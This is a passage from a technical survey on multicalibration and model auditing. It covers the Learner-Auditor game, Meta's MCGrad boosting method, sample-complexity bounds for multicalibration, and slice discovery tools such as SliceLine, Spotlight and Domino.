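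A group found by a heuristic auditor is easy to verify by averaging the model's errors for that group on fresh data. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because the algorithm may have missed a violation. In the example with four combinations, suppose the auditor fits a linear regression to the residuals, using user type and topic as inputs. The errors cancel within each user type and each topic, so the regression gives both inputs a weight of zero and finds no group, even though a linear threshold function could have picked out new users who ask about code.

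### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor during training. They look for the most accurate classifier, allowing random mixtures, whose false positive rate is nearly the same in every group of a class. They treat this as a zero-sum game in which a Learner picks a classifier and an Auditor picks a group. The Learner's loss is the classifier's error rate plus a penalty that depends on the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, weighted by the group's size. The Auditor gains whatever the Learner loses, so its best move is to pick the group with the largest violation, or no group if every gap is within the limit.

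At an equilibrium of this game, the Learner's mixture is as accurate as the limits allow, up to a small error. To find its best move, the Learner solves an ordinary classification task in which the penalty for each mistake depends on the groups the Auditor has picked. The Auditor finds its best move by solving the agnostic learning problem.

If an algorithm could solve both problems exactly, the players would approach an equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds. In each round the Learner responds to all the groups picked so far, with random noise added, and the Auditor answers with the worst group for the Learner's current mixture. For 1,000 examples, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 4.7 million rounds.

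Kearns and colleagues therefore used a simpler procedure in their experiment, called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Each step is faster, but the procedure is proven to converge only in the limit. On data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes and groups defined by linear threshold functions, it produced classifiers that were still usefully accurate and had roughly equal false positive rates across groups. Both players relied on regression as a heuristic, so there may be groups with unequal rates that regression could not find.

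### MCGrad: searching groups and scores together

The most widely deployed method of this kind is MCGrad, which Tax, Haimovich and colleagues developed at Meta (*MCGRAD*, 2025). Its users list features, such as age and country, but not groups. Tax and colleagues report that many engineers struggle to define the relevant groups, and that definitions change with law and policy.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. Its main idea is to give the trees the model's current prediction, or score, as an extra feature. A tree can then split on country, age and score, and one of its leaves might contain users under 25 in Brazil with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. That leaf is a cell in the sense of multicalibration. One fit therefore searches groups and score ranges together, without fixing the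 score intervals beforehand.

A single fit is not enough, because it corrects errors in cells defined by the old scores. If f₀ is the original predictor and f₁ the corrected one, a perfect fit ensures that

E[h(x, f₀(x)) · (y − f₁(x))] = 0 for every tree h.

Multicalibration requires f₁ in both places. The corrections move people to new scores, and a new score may be miscalibrated for the people who now share it. MCGrad therefore repeats the procedure, using the predictions from each round as a feature in the next. Once the predictions stop changing, the old and new scores are the same and the condition becomes multicalibration.

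MCGrad ends each round by fitting a single multiplier, usually just above 1, and applying it to the log-odds of the predictions. Boosting shrinks each tree's contribution to avoid overfitting, which leaves the total correction slightly too small. Without the multiplier, the next round would use many trees to approximate this multiplication, because trees are bad at multiplying a score by a constant.

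MCGrad uses held-out data to choose the number of rounds. It stops at the last round before the log loss, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, rises on these data. If the first round already increases the held-out loss, MCGrad returns the original model unchanged. Otherwise, it refits the chosen number of rounds on all the data.

Another safeguard limits how finely the trees can divide the data. By default, a leaf needs at least 160 examples, and the sum of f(1 − f) over its examples, where f is the predicted probability, must be at least 20. At a predicted probability of 0.5, the first requirement is stricter. At 0.01, the second is stricter, and a leaf needs about 2,000 examples. This prevents the trees from pushing predictions to 0 or 1 on little evidence, but a small group with predictions near 0 or 1 may never get its own leaf.

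### Benchmarks and deployment

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million examples, for tasks such as predicting income, credit default and mortgage approval. The original model was always a logistic regression. For each group, they found the range of scores with the largest total gap between outcomes and predictions, and divided that gap by the variation expected from chance. The multicalibration error is the largest such value over all groups. They computed the error for a short list of groups, and again for a large collection generated by combining features. The table shows how much each method reduced the error on average.

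| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| A single fit of boosted trees with depth 2 | 11.9% | 51% |
| Patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Isotonic regression adjusts the scores of the whole population without using groups. The single fit and the patching algorithm received the list of groups, and their improvements barely extended to groups outside it. MCGrad received only the features and did about equally well on listed and generated groups. It had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for generated groups and on 5 for listed groups.

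With only one round of fitting, MCGrad's error on 6 of the datasets was more than twice as high as with the full method, which used up to 35 rounds. MCGrad's speed does not depend on the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the single fit with listed groups and 5,019 for the patching algorithm.

A logistic regression misses many patterns that trees can find, so some of MCGrad's advantage may come from adding a stronger model. Results from Meta's own systems are more convincing, because the 27 models tested on one platform already consisted of boosted trees. Their scores were adjusted by Platt scaling, a simple correction for the whole population. Engineers ran A/B tests on live traffic to compare each model with a version that used MCGrad in place of Platt scaling. The MCGrad version was significantly better in 24 of the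 27 tests, and replaced the existing model.

On a second platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of some 120 models, and overall calibration error for 86%. In a later period it improved log loss for 80.3% of 65 models. The median improvements in log loss were small, at 1.4% and 0.9%, while the median calibration error fell by more than half. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations.

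All the deployment figures measure performance over each model's whole population. They show that the method is practical and usually improves predictions, but the evidence about individual groups comes from the benchmarks.

### What MCGrad guarantees

*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the theory that MCGrad lacked at first. It proves that the smallest change in predictions between successive rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T after T rounds, if each round's fit is close enough to the best possible. The multicalibration error on the training data then shrinks at the same rate. The paper's bound for new data requires functions that vary smoothly with the score, which trees do not strictly do because their output jumps at each split. In the paper's experiments, held-out data revealed overfitting after too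 many rounds, which supports early stopping.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, ask what the trees must be able to express. If the trees can only add an amount to the scores of a whole group, boosting yields multiaccuracy. If they can also confine the change to one score interval, boosting followed by a final rounding of the scores yields multicalibration. This guarantee holds for the worst group in the class, while the earlier theory, according to the paper, covers only an average over groups.

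The default trees in MCGrad meet this requirement only for simple groups. Each tree has at most five leaves, so at most four splits lead to any leaf. Restricting a leaf to a middle range of scores uses two of those splits. Adding trees together and repeating rounds can partly make up for this limit.

A larger gap is that Globus-Harris and Livni Navon assume that each round finds nearly the best function in the class, and finding it is the same hard learning problem as before. Standard software builds a tree greedily, choosing the split that helps most at each step. In the example with four combinations, splitting by user type or topic alone does not help. The software would therefore make the first split only because of chance differences in the sample, even though two levels of splits would reveal every error. Real groups are seldom so balanced, but the example shows how MCGrad could stop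 while a simple violation remains.

### Does ordinary training already achieve multicalibration?

Training a large neural network to a low enough loss may make this search unnecessary. If a network is miscalibrated on a group that a small network could recognise, adding a patch for that group gives a somewhat larger network with a lower loss. So if a somewhat larger network could hardly improve on the trained one, no such group can remain. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea into a theorem. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that the theorem assumes perfect minimisation of the loss and does not identify how complex the protected groups can be.

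Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested the objection in practice on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, mostly from attributes such as race, sex and age. Their models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. In more than 45,000 runs, they compared ordinary training with two kinds of multicalibration algorithm, the patching algorithm and a newer family based on two-player games. They mainly measured smoothed calibration error in the worst group.

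On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated on the groups too. A small neural network trained on medical expenditure data had a worst-group error of 0.086 after ordinary training, 0.104 after patching and 0.076 after the game-based method. Neither method improved significantly on ordinary training. The exception was a mortgage dataset, where the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Poorly calibrated types of model gained more. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for overconfident scores, patching reduced the worst-group error on the medical data from 0.287 to 0.104, but isotonic regression achieved 0.122 with far less effort.

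Multicalibration helped more on images and text. Hansen and colleagues found that patching reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that detects cancer in tissue slides. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six. On a dataset of online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while patching reduced it to 0.043.

Many settings of the multicalibration algorithms gave no improvement, and trying all the settings took an hour or two on 100,000 examples. The algorithms also needed data that the developer could otherwise have used for training. On the mortgage dataset, the settings that were best for the worst-performing group reduced overall accuracy by about 2%.

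Tax and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. On the listed groups, which they took from Hansen and colleagues, patching reduced their error measure by 36% and isotonic regression reduced it by 16%. MCGrad also improved accuracy measures. The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the calibration gap, while Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence that a gap exists, which grows with the square root of the sample size. The largest datasets in the Tax study have 16 times as many examples as the largest tabular dataset in the earlier one, so a gap of the same size would count four times as much, even if the earlier study would have found it too small to matter.

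The studies also differ in which groups they cover. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. That check takes little effort, but it covers only the 10 or 20 groups on the list. On the generated groups in the MCGrad benchmarks, isotonic regression removed less than a tenth of the error on average, and on 3 of the 11 datasets it increased the error.

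## How many labelled examples the guarantee needs

Even an auditor that never missed a failing group would need enough labelled examples to tell a real calibration error from chance. The sample complexity of multicalibration is the smallest number of examples with which some learning algorithm can reach a group-weighted error of at most ε, with probability at least 2/3, whatever the distribution of the data. Theorists usually state it as a power of 1/ε and drop constants and logarithmic factors, so numbers calculated from these rates are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They are useful for comparing tasks but not for planning a dataset.

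Calibration without groups needs relatively few labelled examples. A developer can average the outcomes in a sample and give every input that average as its score. This predictor is calibrated, although it cannot distinguish any two inputs. Estimating the average to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, or about 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

### From ε⁻⁷ to ε⁻³

Early guarantees for multicalibration used different error measures, which made them hard to compare. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, published in April 2026, converts them all to the group-weighted error. For a tolerance α and a minimum group mass γ, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about 1/(α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2)) examples. A group with mass below γ can add at most γ to the group-weighted error, so setting both α and γ to about ε keeps this error to about ε for every group. The algorithm then needs about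 ε^(−11/2) · ε^(−3/2) = ε⁻⁷ examples.

Later algorithms go through the examples one at a time. For each example, the algorithm commits to a probability distribution over scores before it sees the outcome, then adjusts its rule for the next one. The final predictor answers each query by picking one of these rules at random. Since the algorithm fixes each rule before the next example arrives, it always tests the rule on fresh data. Gupta and colleagues used this approach to reach a rate of ε⁻⁴ in 2022, and an algorithm that Noarov and colleagues published in 2025 leads to ε⁻³. The April 2026 paper proves that no algorithm can do better.

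| Result | Rate | Examples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patching algorithm, 2017 | ε⁻⁷ | 100 trillion |
| One example at a time, 2022 | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| One example at a time, 2025 | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Proven minimum for any algorithm, 2026 | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Calibration without groups | ε⁻² | 10,000 |

The improvement from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ comes from a tighter limit on the error in score intervals that receive few examples. Suppose the predictor uses K score intervals. Treating all scores in an interval as equal adds an error of about 1/K, so K has to be about 1/ε. After T examples, the 2022 analysis limits the error in each interval to about 1/√T. These limits add up to K/√T, which falls to ε only when T reaches K²/ε² = ε⁻⁴. But an interval that receives only a fraction π of the examples cannot build up that much error, and the 2025 algorithm limits it to about √(π/T). Because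 the fractions sum to 1, these limits add up to at most √(K/T), so T = K/ε² = ε⁻³ examples are enough.

A rough count gives the same answer. Each of the 1/ε score intervals needs an average accurate to within ε, which takes 1/ε² examples, so the total is 1/ε³.

### Why billions of groups add little

These rates depend on the number of groups only through its logarithm. The chance that an average over T fresh examples is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially as Tε² grows. If an algorithm needs N accurate averages, the chance that at least one fails is at most N times as large. Increasing T by an amount proportional to log N offsets that factor.

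Multicalibration involves several averages for each group because its error adds up the gaps in K score intervals, counting each gap in full whether the scores are too high or too low. The proof turns this total into an ordinary average by giving each interval a plus or minus sign. The total gap is the largest of the 2^K signed sums, so N is |G| · 2^K, where |G| is the number of groups, and log N is log|G| + K log 2. With 100 score intervals, the second term is 69, while the first is only 22 for the 3.5 billion groups that twenty yes/no attributes define.

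The algorithm in the April 2026 paper still needs about ε⁻³ · log|G| examples. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) reduces this to about ε⁻³ + ε⁻² · log|G|. At ε = 0.01, covering 3.5 billion groups then raises the number of examples from 1 million to about 1.2 million.

### Why some data require ε⁻³ examples

Before 2026, the best lower bound was ε^(−5/2), which Gibbs and Tibshirani proved for predictors that give each input a fixed score. Their bound already applies to calibrated multiaccuracy. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* raises the bound for multicalibration to ε⁻³ and extends it to randomized predictors. The proof constructs data on which a multicalibrated predictor must be accurate for nearly every input, then shows that this accuracy requires at least on the order of ε⁻³ examples.

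Suppose a chatbot receives m kinds of prompt equally often, with m somewhat below 1/ε, and the kinds are grouped into pairs in order of increasing risk. The learner may know the risk of the first kind in each pair, but the second is either equally risky or riskier by one small step, proportional to 1/m. Each pair starts four steps above the start of the previous one. In one version with 16 kinds, the first pair has risks of 0.250 and either 0.250 or 0.254, and the second has 0.266 and either 0.266 or 0.270. The risks form a staircase whose exact shape depends on m/2 hidden bits, one per pair. The number of staircases used in the proof grows exponentially with m, and any two of them differ in at least an eighth of their bits, as in an error-correcting code.

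Calibration without groups would allow a single score for all the prompts, without learning any of the bits. The groups in the proof rule this out. Among the prompts that receive some score v, the score is too high for those with a risk below v and too low for those with a risk above it. Because the risk rises along the list, all the overestimated prompts come before the underestimated ones. If a group contains only the part of the list before the risk passes v, the errors at that score are all in one direction and can't cancel. A predictor calibrated on every such initial stretch must therefore give scores close to the true risks.

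A class with one group for each initial stretch would have m groups. The proof uses far fewer when ε is small, on the order of log⁴(1/ε), so the guarantee can need many labelled examples even when the class is small. The proof divides the list into blocks of 1 prompt, then separately into blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Any initial stretch consists of at most one block of each size. For example, the first 13 prompts are a block of 8, a block of 4 and a block of 1. Each block receives a short string of pluses and minuses, and the strings of different blocks of the same size are almost uncorrelated. For each block size and each position in the strings, one group contains the prompts whose block has a plus there, and another contains those whose block has a minus. Weighted sums of these groups closely approximate any block, and therefore any initial stretch. So the average distance between the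 scores and the true risks is at most the multicalibration error times a factor of order log m.

The last part of the argument compares the information the learner needs with the information each example supplies. If the scores are, on average, within a small fraction of a step of the true risks, only one staircase in the collection fits them, and anyone who has the predictor can read off all the hidden bits. The examples must have supplied that information, which is proportional to m. Two risks that differ by about 1/m produce nearly identical outcomes, so by the standard measure of information, one outcome contributes only about 1/m² towards telling them apart. By Fano's inequality, a basic result in information theory, the learner needs at least about m ÷ (1/m²) = m³ examples. Since m is close to 1/ε, that is about ε⁻³.

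The bound holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power, but it describes the worst case. Real data does not have to look like a staircase with hidden steps. Fewer examples can be enough when the groups allow a coarser predictor.

### When a short list of groups is cheaper

For a short, fixed list of groups, the number of examples needed grows as ε⁻² when ε shrinks, the same rate as for calibration without groups. Membership in |G| groups divides the inputs into at most 2^|G| parts, each with its own combination of memberships. A developer can estimate the average outcome in each part and use it as the score. Every group is a union of whole parts, so the predictor is calibrated on every group, up to sampling error. This takes about 2^|G| · ε⁻² examples, and 2^|G| is constant because the number of groups is fixed.

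The advantage disappears quickly as the list of groups grows. At ε = 0.01, five groups define at most 32 parts and need about 320,000 examples, a third of the number required by the general rate. Seven groups define up to 128 parts and need 1.28 million examples, more than the general rate requires. Twenty groups would need about 10 billion. The method suits an audit of a few named groups, but not the large classes for which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration.

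### Predictors without randomness

Until June 2026, every algorithm known to reach the ε⁻³ rate produced a randomized predictor, so two identical patients could receive different risk scores, and an auditor could not reproduce a score by running the predictor again. The best known algorithm for fixed scores needed about ε⁻⁶ examples, or a trillion at ε = 0.01. Noarov and Roth then proved that fixed scores can also be achieved at the ε⁻³ rate.

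The obvious approach, tossing the coins once for each input and keeping the results, can fail, as an example from their paper shows. Suppose a chatbot receives only two prompts, equally often. The first never leads to harm and the second always does. A random predictor gives the first prompt a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. It gives the second a score of 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. One in three prompts scored 1/3 leads to harm, and two in three scored 2/3 do, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

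If the scores are fixed and both prompts receive 1/3, half of the prompts with that score cause harm, so the error is 1/6. Giving both prompts 2/3 leads to the same error. If the first prompt receives 1/3 and the second 2/3, the error is 1/3, and the reverse assignment is worse. Calibration depended on mixing the two prompts in exact proportions, which no fixed assignment of these two scores can preserve.

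The problem arises only for inputs that recur, because if no input appears twice, nobody can distinguish a coin tossed in advance from one tossed on the spot. For very common inputs, the algorithm can estimate the outcome rate directly. But with ε⁻³ examples, direct estimates are accurate enough only for inputs with a mass above about ε, and tossing the coins in advance is safe only for inputs with a mass below about ε³. At ε = 0.01, neither method covers inputs that each make up between a millionth and a hundredth of the data.

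Noarov and Roth close this gap by making the amount of randomness depend on how common an input is. Their algorithm first uses part of the data to calculate a confidence interval for each input's outcome rate. An input that occurs N times gets an interval of width proportional to 1/√N, and one that occurs at most once gets the whole range from 0 to 1. The algorithm then learns a random predictor whose scores for each input must lie in or very near its interval, and finally fixes the coin tosses. Fixing them changes little, because common inputs have little randomness left and each rare input has too little probability mass to matter much. In the example, both intervals shrink towards the true rates of 0 and 1, so the scores of 1/3 and 2/3 are no longer allowed.

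### What weaker and stronger guarantees cost

Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. When the family of tests is finite, this takes only about log(number of tests)/ε² examples. Noarov and Roth prove this for predictors with fixed scores too. For a yes/no outcome y and predicted probability p(x), the difference between a test's results on real and simulated data is the average of a(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x)), where a is how much the outcome changes the test's result. Each test therefore checks a single average instead of a sum over 1/ε score intervals.

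Multiaccuracy on a million groups amounts to a million such tests. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so at ε = 0.01 this takes some 140,000 examples. Low-degree multicalibration needs one test for each combination of group and power of the score, so the rate stays at ε⁻² if the degree is fixed. Full multicalibration needs a separate test for every pattern of signs across the score intervals, so the logarithm of the number of tests is about 1/ε and the rate returns to ε⁻³.

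Multicalibration to a given accuracy takes about as many examples whether gaps are squared or not. An average squared gap of ε takes only ε^(−3/2) examples, but an average gap of 0.01 corresponds to an average squared gap of about 0.0001, so reaching it still takes about a million examples.

The number of labelled examples needed rises steeply when a predictor has to estimate several related quantities. Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that plans its capacity by predicting the mean and variance of each patient's length of stay, along with its skewness, which captures the effect of rare long stays. Variance cannot be multicalibrated on its own, and skewness is meaningful only relative to the mean and variance, so the predictor has to be calibrated on all three jointly. Among patients in a group who receive the same three predictions, those predictions should match the actual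 mean, variance and skewness of their stays.

With 1/ε possible values for each of k quantities, there are ε⁻ᵏ combinations of predictions, and each combination takes 1/ε² examples. In August 2026, Lu and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of ε^−(k+2), under conditions that their main examples satisfy:

| Quantities predicted | Rate | Examples at ε = 0.1 | Examples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
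| Mean | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Mean and mean absolute deviation | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| A quantile and the average outcome beyond it | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Mean, variance and skewness | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

A guarantee for a quantile alone needs no more labelled examples than one for a mean, provided the outcomes are not too concentrated at single values. The average outcome beyond a quantile, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is a common measure of financial risk.

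### Infinite classes of groups

Many useful classes contain infinitely many groups. Linear threshold functions are one example, because their weights can be any real numbers. For such classes, the VC dimension d, which measures how finely the groups can divide the inputs, replaces log|G|. For linear threshold functions of 99 attributes, d is 100.

This substitution works because groups that differ on only a tiny fraction of the inputs can share one representative. The number of representatives grows roughly as (1/ε)^d, so its logarithm is proportional to d, apart from a factor of log(1/ε). Noarov and Roth obtain a rate of ε⁻³ + d · ε⁻², which is about 2 million examples for d = 100 and ε = 0.01. Choosing the representatives requires only unlabelled inputs. However, Noarov and Roth's algorithm has to go through the representatives one by one, and in this example there would be about 10²⁰⁰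 of them.

A practical algorithm instead has to search the class with a learning algorithm, as MCGrad does with decision trees. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, asked whether this requires more data. The learner can access the class only through an oracle that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. About d · ε⁻³ examples are enough, or 100 million in the same case. For the best earlier algorithms of this kind, the number of examples needed grew as ε⁻⁷ or faster.

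Some of the extra examples are unavoidable. Okoroafor proved that if d is at least about 1/ε, and at most some fixed power of it, any algorithm that makes a polynomial number of calls to the oracle needs about d · ε⁻³ examples in the worst case. The proof hides the few groups that matter among exponentially many random decoys. Whatever examples and weights the algorithm submits, some decoy fits them at least as well as the important groups do, so the oracle can always return a decoy. The algorithm then learns nothing useful about the class from the oracle and has to work out about d/ε hidden signs from the data alone, each of which takes about 1/ε² examples.

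This result relies on decoys in an artificial construction, so it does not show that any familiar class is hard. An algorithm that exploits the structure of linear threshold functions, for example, could need less data. In practice, computation may be a tighter limit than data. Okoroafor's algorithm makes about d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle, or 100 million for d = 100 and a modest accuracy of ε = 0.1. Each call solves an agnostic learning problem, which can itself be hard.

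### Checking a predictor that someone else trained

A regulator or a customer may want to measure the multicalibration error of an existing predictor instead of training a new one. In *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020) studied the related problem of how many examples are needed before the measured error is close to the true error for every predictor in a given class at once. They stress that accurate measurement across the class is neither necessary nor sufficient for the class to contain a multicalibrated predictor. With enough data, a developer might learn that every predictor in the class has a large multicalibration error.

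For a single predictor with k distinct scores, Okoroafor shows that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough to estimate the error to within ε. With d = k = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 2 million examples. But calculating the estimate can be infeasible even when the oracle is fast. The ordinary multicalibration error is the largest total gap across all the scores for any one group. The predictor may be too high for a group at some scores and too low at others, so an exact search would have to try all 2^k combinations of too high and too low. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the error to within a certain constant factor for every class. For some classes it is therefore computationally easier to train a multicalibrated predictor than to measure how far an existing one falls short.

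An auditor who accepts a rougher estimate needs fewer than 4k calls to the oracle, where k is the number of scores. The estimate is then right to within a factor of √k, plus a small additive error. With 100 scores, that means fewer than 400 calls and a factor of ten. The auditor can instead measure a stricter error, which is computed from the worst group at each score separately, as in strict multicalibration. This takes only 2k calls, but the number of examples rises to about kd/ε², or 100 million in the same case.

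### What rare groups require

All these rates use the group-weighted error, in which a small group counts for little. Suppose a group makes up 0.001 of the data and a developer wants its average calibration gap to be at most 0.05. A gap of 0.05 contributes 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 to the group-weighted error, so ε has to be 0.00005. The general rate of ε⁻³ then gives 8 trillion labelled examples.

This figure leaves out constants and logarithms. The calculation converts a general guarantee into one for rare groups, which is wasteful because it requires a total error of at most 0.00005 in every group, including the largest, although the developer only asked for 0.05. The original bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sets the tolerance and the minimum mass separately. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.001, it gives about 4.5 × 10¹¹ examples, which is lower by a factor of 18 even though its general rate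 is much worse. Both figures come from upper bounds on the number needed, so an algorithm designed for rare groups might need far fewer examples.

Under the general rate, a typical dataset supports only a weak guarantee. The largest dataset in the MCGrad benchmarks has 3.2 million examples, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.007. This limits the average gap to 0.07 for a group that makes up a tenth of the data, and to 0.7 for a group that makes up a hundredth. Almost any predictor would meet the second limit. Actual errors may be much smaller, as they often are in experiments, but the general theorem does not guarantee this.

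A named group needs far fewer labelled examples. Estimating its average outcome to within 0.05 takes about 1/0.05² = 400 members. If the group makes up 0.001 of the population, finding that many takes about 400,000 random draws. Calibrating scores for the group and its subgroups, with an error of 0.05 measured against the group instead of the whole population, would take about 1/0.05³ = 8,000 members, or 8 million draws. If the input alone shows who belongs to the group, the developer can identify the members first and label only them.

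## Automated slice discovery methods

Checking a named group takes far fewer labelled examples than guaranteeing a model's behaviour across a whole class of groups, but someone first has to name the group. Slice discovery methods are designed to automate this step. They take a model, a set of labelled evaluation examples and the model's errors on them, and return candidate groups of examples, called slices, on which the model does unusually badly.

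*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two requirements for a useful slice. The model must do worse on it, which in the paper's experiments meant an accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside. The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something an expert in the subject would recognise. One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the model learned to look for the drain and often missed collapsed lungs in patients without one. A doctor would immediately understand the slice "patients without chest drains", even if the hospital's records do not show who has a drain.

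### Describing a failure and correcting it

Multicalibration improves a model's predictions but doesn't necessarily describe the people who were getting bad ones. The function behind a correction may not match any group in the class, and MCGrad's corrections are sums of many small trees, so the developer may never learn who those people were. Slice discovery describes a group on which the model may perform poorly, which can help a developer decide to collect more data, delay a release or warn users. However, the proposed slice may be a false alarm, and the method may miss worse ones.

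Multicalibration and slice discovery also detect different faults. Suppose a chatbot answers half the prompts in some group wrongly, and nothing in the prompts shows which half. A predictor that gives every prompt in the group a 0.5 chance of a wrong answer is perfectly calibrated on that group, so multicalibration changes nothing. Slice discovery would report the group if the chatbot is usually right elsewhere. Suppose instead that the chatbot is wrong on 10% of the prompts in another group, the same as its overall rate, but the predictor gives them a 2% chance of a wrong answer. Multicalibration would correct the prediction, but slice discovery would find nothing unusual because it uses only the chatbot's errors.

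In multicalibration, whether a user belongs to a group depends only on the input, so the predictor can patch its prediction for a new user. Domino's slices can also depend on the correct answer, which is unknown when the model is in use. These slices can guide what training data to collect, but they do not directly identify which new users are at risk.

### Searching combinations of features

In tabular data, a slice can be a combination of feature values, such as "men with a doctorate". *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, an early tool for finding such slices. It starts with single feature values and adds conditions one at a time. For each slice, it calculates the difference between the model's average loss, a measure of error, on the slice and on all other examples, then divides this difference by the typical spread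 of individual losses. It reports slices where this ratio exceeds a threshold and the difference is statistically significant, listing those with the fewest conditions first.

In one example, a model uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. The loss also rose with education, from 0.44 for people with a bachelor's degree to 0.56 for the about 400 people with a doctorate.

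Slice Finder does not report a slice if a simpler version already qualifies. Once "men" is on the list, "men with a doctorate" cannot appear, however badly the model does on them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method scores every slice S and returns the K slices with the highest scores:

score(S) = α · (ē_S/ē − 1) − (1 − α) · (n/|S| − 1).

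Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error over all n examples, |S| is the number of examples in the slice, and α sets the weight of errors relative to size. The whole dataset scores zero. Most of the SliceLine experiments used α = 0.95. At that setting, a slice with 5% of the data and three times the average error scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A slice with 1% of the data and five times the average error scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15, so SliceLine would not report it, because it reports only slices with positive scores.

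SliceLine can skip checking most combinations of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove examples, so neither its size nor its total error can grow. From the slices it has already checked, the algorithm calculates the highest score a new combination could reach. If that score is not above zero, or is too low to make the K best so far, the algorithm discards the combination and every slice that adds conditions to it. It does the same with slices below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.

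Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 of 10,000 prompts wrong, 20 of them at night. With α = 0.95, the formula gives a slice a score above zero only if the slice contains more than 1/19 of all errors, which here means at least 53. Any combination that includes "at night" has at most 20 errors, so SliceLine skips all such combinations without scanning the data again.

This makes an exact search practical on some very large tables. Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on 192 million rows of advertising data with 75.6 million distinct feature values. It searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster. But only 209 of the feature values met the minimum size, so the search ignored every group defined by any of the others. SliceLine is exact only for groups that are fairly large and account for a substantial share of the errors. On some other datasets, overlapping features left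 so many large combinations that Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions.

Images and free text have no ready-made columns to search. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) instead runs SliceLine on metadata about each image, such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden from view. The search can find only slices that can be defined with that metadata.

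### Clustering in an embedding space

Other methods need no columns because they use an embedding, which represents each image or text as a list of numbers, with similar items close together. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the last hidden layer of the model they are testing and look for a region where the model's average loss is high. An example at position x_i gets the weight

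k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes the region smaller. The method adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the sum of the weights above a minimum. Without this minimum, the region could shrink to the single worst example. To find another region, the method reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

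d'Eon and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had learned only from English. Nobody had labelled the reviews by language. For a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the regions included faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. The results for question answering and chest X-rays were less clear. The minimum total weight was 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because d'Eon and colleagues could see no common theme in much smaller regions.

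Domino fits several clusters at once and also names them:

1. It embeds the examples with a model such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of pictures and captions and places a picture close to text that describes it.
2. It fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of model predictions.
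3. For each cluster, it takes the average embedding and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. From a prepared list, it then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

For an example with embedding z, correct label y and model prediction ŷ, the mixture model maximises the likelihood

Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z | S_j) · P(y | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ | S_j)^γ,

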